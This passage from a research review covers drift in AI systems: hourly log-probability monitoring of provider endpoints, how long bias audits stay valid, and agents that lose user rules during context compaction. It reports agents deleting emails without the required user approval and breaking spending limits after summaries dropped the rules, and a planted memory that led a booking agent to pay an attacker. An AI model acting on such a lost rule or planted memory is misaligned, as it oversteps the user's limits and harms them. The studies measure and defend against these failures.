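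The researchers tested this on 290 versions of five small open models, whose weights they had altered by fine-tuning, adding random noise or deleting some of the weights. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. The table compares it with two alternatives, including Gao and colleagues' comparison of sampled tokens. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

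| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of sampled tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

Cost can limit how long models are monitored. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the runs cost $5 a day.

### Changes at 189 endpoints

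The researchers then checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. In the table, "endpoint-years" is the total monitoring time across each provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
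| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic and DeepSeek | 9 | 1.9 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that hosts an open model can still change its software, its hardware or the precision of the weights. Most of the endpoints served open models, which explains part of the imbalance. If all the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure served closed models, the rates were about 1.1 changes a year per open model and 0.3 per closed model.

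No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

The true number of changes is probably higher, because the rule for raising an alarm was strict. S had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1, a level at which the listed probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. A drop from 60% to 55% would have been far too small to raise an alarm. The absence of alarms at OpenAI is weak evidence of stability. Even if each endpoint had 0.4 changes a year large enough to trigger the rule, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years.

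A detected change may not affect meaning. The listed tokens include very unlikely ones, and a token whose probability rises from 0.01% to 0.03% will still hardly ever appear in an answer. In one case at Chutes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers suspect a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that converts between text and tokens.

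The method can also miss a change of meaning. The first token after "x" reveals little about how a shop's chatbot describes its refund policy, and a provider could make long answers shorter without affecting that token. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it works only where the service reports log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 of 710 working endpoints reported them.

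### Version drift and product drift

Facchini separates two kinds of change that can happen under one model name. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it serves the model, for example with new infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind the name.

Providers acknowledge both version drift and product drift. Facchini reviewed the public documents of six companies in October 2026. OpenAI states that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output. Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Both changes are version drift. On 8 October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is product drift. Google announced this in a changelog,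 so a customer who looked only at the replies would have missed it.

Serving faults can also cause version drift. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults from that August and September. One sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Another sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had missed the decline users were reporting. A monitor that sends one request an hour would encounter a fault affecting 0.8% of requests about once every five days, and its operators would probably dismiss the result as noise.

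Changes to the standing instructions that a provider gives a model can have a similar effect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* lists three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions. The company blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

### How long an audit result stays valid

An audit tests a model on one date, but people may rely on the result for much longer. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and accepts each result for up to a year. Facchini tested whether such a result would still hold after a year. In the test, models decided how much to invest in a start-up, and the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied.

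Of the four models in the September 2025 audit, Facchini could retest only GPT-4.1 under the same name a year later. Each audit used the same 5,400 prompts. The table shows three of the nine effects, in standard deviations of the amount invested.

| Effect on the investment | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elite university instead of a less prestigious one | +0.47 | +0.37 |
| French name instead of a White American one | +0.30 | 0.00 |
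| Chinese university instead of an American one | −0.24 | −0.10 |

A joint test of all nine effects found a difference between the two audits (p = 0.005). No single effect had changed significantly once Facchini corrected for testing nine of them and allowed for the prompts using only 36 names. With so few names, a joint test can also find differences too easily. The evidence that the pattern changed is therefore moderate, and it does not identify the cause. The 2025 records lack the model name that the service returned, so the service may have switched models without notice.

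GPT-4.1 gave almost the same elite-university effect (+0.38) when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later. The effect changed more in other models over the same period, rising from 0.71 to 0.88 for Claude Fable 5.1 and falling from 0.34 to 0.17 for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the fall was not significant once Facchini allowed for the small number of names. Both shifts are larger than GPT-4.1's change over a year. With only one repeat per model, it is unclear how much of this is drift and how much is ordinary variation between runs.

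How long a result stays valid also depends on what was measured. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in all 16 runs on the original pitch, so an earlier finding about the direction of the bias would still hold, but an estimate of its size would be out of date. DeepSeek's bias also changed in form between the 2025 model and its successor. The gap in funding rates between the two groups grew from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts given to funded founders shrank from about €30,000 to €9,000. Someone who tracked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had nearly disappeared.

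Providers' notice periods don't solve the problem. The longest notice that any of the six companies said they would give before withdrawing a model was six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would stay the same. OpenAI and Mistral both stated six months but gave about three months' notice for the models in the study.

Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever a provider announces a change, and recording which model version produced each answer. Both are sensible, but they work better for product drift than for version drift, because providers often don't announce version drift. Claude Fable 5.1's results shifted while the model name in its replies stayed the same. So an organisation that relies on an audit also needs to rerun part of it regularly, with the original prompts and scoring rules. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompts only because the exact files from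 2025 still existed.

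## How does meaning shift within long outputs, conversations and repeated rewriting?

A long text generated in a single run can start with correct statements and go wrong later. Text that models rewrite many times tends to take on the model's typical tone and length. An agent that summarises its own history often drops the user's rules. Some of these shifts level off, but a lost rule doesn't come back by itself, and an overall similarity score may not show that it is missing.

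### Long texts that start correct and turn wrong

Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had LLaMa2-70B write 500 short biographies. A program split each one into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. To measure whether the errors come late, the researchers defined a drift score for a text with N facts:

max over k of ½ × [(share of the first k facts that are correct) + (share of the other N − k facts that are wrong)].

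Suppose a text has eight facts: correct, correct, correct, wrong, wrong, correct, wrong, wrong. A split after the third fact gives ½ × (3/3 + 4/5) = 0.90. A split after the sixth gives ½ × (4/6 + 2/2) = 0.83. The highest value for any split is 0.90, so that is the text's score, and the drift point comes after the third fact.

Nine models, from LLaMa2-7B to GPT-4, had average scores between 0.76 and 0.80. Spataru and colleagues consider this very high, because they expect about 0.5 when correct and wrong facts are mixed. But the score always uses the best split, which inflates it. LLaMa2-70B's biographies had about 44 facts, 45% of them correct. If such a text starts with a correct fact, splitting it there already gives about 0.78. Better evidence comes from a test that shuffled the facts, in which more than 40% of the biographies were significantly more ordered than chance would explain.

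Stopping early makes the remaining text more accurate:

| Method | Facts per biography | Share correct | Correct facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 43.9 | 44.6% | All |
| Stop at the drift point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 41.8% |
| Stop when agreement with other samples drops | 13.4 | 67.6% | 46.3% |
| The same, choosing the best of five versions of each sentence | 17.1 | 67.2% | 53.7% |

Stopping exactly at the drift point is impractical because it requires knowing which facts are wrong. The practical rule has the model write three more biographies of the same person and ends the output when a new sentence agrees with them much less than the first sentence did. Like semantic entropy, this rule relies on invented details varying between runs. It also loses about half of the correct facts, so it suits tasks where a false statement does more harm than a missing one.

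A correct answer can also turn wrong later in a conversation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, gave nine newer models up to eight follow-up messages that tried to talk them out of a correct answer. If the risk of giving in at turn t is h(t), the chance of staying correct through turn t is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

With a constant risk of 10%, only 43% of answers would survive all eight turns.

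A sharp change between consecutive user messages, measured by embeddings, was associated with a higher risk, while a large total change over the conversation was associated with a lower one. Li and colleagues suggest that the models adapt. Another likely reason is that the total only gets large in conversations that have already survived several turns, and those may involve questions the model answers well.

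### What repeated rewriting does to a text

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed texts along chains of 50 model calls, where each call received only the previous call's text. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They measured toxicity, positivity, length and reading difficulty at every step.

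They then fitted a straight line to each property:

value after the chain = I + s × value before the chain.

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves every text towards the same value, I/(1 − s), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 400 characters and s is 0.2, a text of 2,000 characters shrinks to 800 after one chain and 560 after two, and approaches 500 with further repetition.

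Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero. On average, GPT-3.5 shortened texts and GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. The attractors were strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so a tighter instruction preserved more of the original.

Results from the first step often predicted later results poorly. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first but much more toxic after nine steps.

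These four properties describe style more than meaning. A refund period could change from 30 days to 14 without noticeably affecting any of them. The study therefore shows that texts converge in tone and form, but it does not show how many of their facts are preserved.

### Does drift in a conversation level off?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) gave models a rewriting task with explicit rules requiring three bullet points, a formal tone and 100 to 200 words, while the user increasingly asked for things like a conversational style and personal anecdotes. They also had models play customers in simulated shopping and airline conversations. At each turn, they measured how far a model's token probabilities diverged from those of the reference model, GPT-4.1.

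Over eight to ten turns, the divergence D fluctuated around a fairly steady level instead of growing. To estimate this level, they fitted

D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t).

If b is negative, high values of D tend to fall, and the expected change is zero at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, this level was 20.4 without reminders of the user's goal and 17.6 with them. Across the three models tested, reminders also raised a judge's ratings by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

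A negative b is weak evidence that something counteracts drift. If D were pure noise around a fixed average, b would be about −1, because a lower value normally follows an unusually high one. The results do show that drift need not grow without limit, at least over ten turns. But a steady distance from GPT-4.1 isn't necessarily good, because a model that lost the user's goal in the second turn and never recovered it could also look stable.

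### Rules that disappear from an agent's summary

An agent that works for hours eventually fills its context window, the amount of text its model can read at once. Many systems then use compaction, which replaces the older text with a summary. The summary usually keeps the goal and the progress so far, because the agent needs them for the next step. It can easily lose a rule such as "ask before deleting anything", because the description of the task seems complete without it.

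In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but after compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 of them.

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Repeating the rule after compaction reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have continued because a summary can also distort the task. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam.

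In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different rules into long chat, tool-use and research histories. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the rules. The rules were unrelated to the histories, which may have made them easier to drop. But when the researchers used 126 rules that occurred naturally in programming tasks, no method kept more than 28.6%.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports similar tests on seven models. No model broke the rule when it was in context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never been given a rule. In a check that included attempts to manipulate the summary, the models broke the rule in 38% of runs where the summary had dropped it and in none where the summary had kept it. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by 6 points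 for rules that models often follow without being told.

Chen also gave each model's summaries to other models. The table shows how often the agent broke a company-specific rule, with 15 runs per cell:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main test largely because its own summaries kept the rules. Anyone testing an agent should therefore also test the model that writes its summaries. When Chen raised the summary limit from 15 words to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%.

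The most effective remedy is to store the rules outside the summary. Chen put the rule back after every compaction, which used about 47 tokens and eliminated the violations in the main test. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any rules into a separate list. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, 93% to 96% of answers then followed the rule, up from about 54%.

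An agent can lose a rule during compaction and still score well on ordinary tasks. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that two models' performance hardly changed when compaction started at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. An agent can reread its files, but it can't recover a rule that appeared only in the conversation if the compaction summary omits it.

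Compaction can also make agents lose track of their progress. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), compaction at later points hurt search tasks but helped coding tasks, and agents that lost information often repeated work until they ran out of budget. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), the share of long, repetitive runs rose from 11% to 23% with compaction in a group of weaker data-analysis agents, while GPT-5.4 gained 6.4 points on one of the benchmarks.

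### Checking each rule separately

Some agents keep a memory between sessions and rewrite it as they learn. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. After several rewrites, the memory says that the user loves very spicy food, and the agent recommends wings made with one of the hottest peppers. They define the drift of a memory M from a reference K as

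δ = 1 − cos(E(M), E(K)),

where E is an embedding model. A permanent log of what the user originally said can serve as K.

Lam and colleagues argue that if each rewrite adds at most ε of drift, then T rewrites add at most T × ε. Correcting the memory against the log after every N rewrites would lower this limit to about N × ε. With ε = 0.01, 100 rewrites could add as much as 1.0, but correcting after every 10 would limit the drift to about 0.1 at most. The argument assumes that the corrections work, and the paper reports no experiments. T × ε is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that drift keeps growing.

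The formula has the same weakness as other embedding scores. Frias found a similarity of 0.96 after "withhold" became "administer", which the formula would score as a drift of only 0.04.

Such a change barely affects the embedding of a longer memory. Suppose that embedding is the average of the embeddings of 40 unrelated statements. Reversing one statement in this way would give a drift of about 0.001, and deleting it would give about 0.013. Rewording all 40 without changing their meaning could easily give more drift than either, so a dropped "not" or a limit raised from $200 to $2,000 could go unnoticed.

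Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) offer weak evidence in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* that similarity is also a poor guide to whether two messages serve the same function. They replaced messages with others from the same dialogue and measured how much the substitutes helped to predict the next message. The substitutes most similar to the originals lost 92% of the originals' predictive value, while the least similar lost 90%.

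A more reliable method is to check each rule separately, using a judge or an entailment model to decide whether the rule follows from the summary. The rule doesn't have to entail the summary in return, because the summary will normally contain other information. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge. This method produces a list of missing rules instead of a single number, so one reversed or deleted rule is visible even when the other 39 are intact. Someone still has to identify the rules first, and the judge can make mistakes. A rule that survives may also have no effect, as in the two sessions where the agent deleted emails even though the summary had kept the rule.

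### Comparing the actions that follow

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, compare what an agent does with different memories. They look for misleading memories, including ones planted by an attacker. The method has four steps:

1. Save the agent's state just before it acts, including the memories it has retrieved.
2. Have a language model rewrite one memory to remove any suspicious instruction but keep the harmless facts.
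3. Continue from the saved state twice, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one, using the same random seed.
4. Extract the first action from each run and compare the two.

The program converts both actions to a canonical form, then compares them exactly to check whether the tool, its inputs or the order of calls has changed. "Delete email 17" and "suggest deleting email 17" count as different actions, however similar the memories that led to them were. The full score also records whether the rewrite stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or allowed the agent to complete its task.

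In one example, an airline-booking agent retrieved five memories, and one that looked routine led it to send the payment to an attacker. The memory that looked most suspicious was harmless, and only rewriting the routine-looking one changed the agent's harmful action.

Testing five memories this way takes five extra runs, which is too slow for a live service. Pan and colleagues therefore train another model on these comparisons to predict the score before the agent acts. The method can also miss two memories that contain the same bad instruction, because rewriting only one of them may change nothing.

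The same approach can show whether a lost rule matters. GLM broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

### When the user changes the instructions

All these checks need a reference to compare against, but the user's first instruction may be out of date. If a user raises a hotel budget from $200 to $300 a night, a memory that records $300 differs from the original instruction but is correct. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing drift from a legitimate update is still an open problem.

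Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, built the IntentFlux benchmark to study such changes. They took tasks with existing graders, such as programming exercises, mathematics problems and database queries, and split each into separate requirements. A simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements during a conversation until only those of the original task remain. The grader then judges the answer against these final requirements. The benchmark includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict.

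Eight models fully solved 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final version of each task in a single message, but only 18% to 26% after the conversations with the most changes. The length of the conversations explains little of this drop. The average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for control conversations with the same number of turns but no changes, and 0.469 for the matching conversations with changes.

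The next table compares ways of handling the conversation history for one model, Qwen3.5-122B, on conversations of medium difficulty:

| What the model worked from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | 0.367 |
| Rolling summary | 0.354 |
| Two-stage compaction | 0.392 |
| Conversation plus a model's list of current requirements | 0.467 |
| Conversation plus the correct list of current requirements | 0.549 |
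| Final task in a single message | 0.778 |

Summarising made little difference. A summary can include both the old value and the new one, or a conclusion the model drew from the old value. A list of current requirements helped more because it leaves out anything the user has replaced or withdrawn.

A check of each rule should therefore look for two kinds of error. If A is the set of requirements now in force and M is the set in the agent's memory, then

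missing = A \ M and outdated = M \ A,

where A \ M means everything in A that is not in M. Suppose a user says not to book without confirmation, raises the budget from $200 to $300, and withdraws a request to avoid the airport. The agent's summary says, "Book a hotel away from the airport for under $200." The confirmation rule and the new budget are missing, while the old budget and the airport condition are outdated. A separate list of rules can have the same problem if the program adds new rules but never removes old ones.

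Even the correct list of requirements recovered less than half of the lost score. The old messages were still in the conversation and may have kept influencing the answers. In a separate test with live tools, the average score was 0.103 lower after a changing conversation than when the agent received the final task directly. This gap no longer appeared when the user restated the final requirements at the end.
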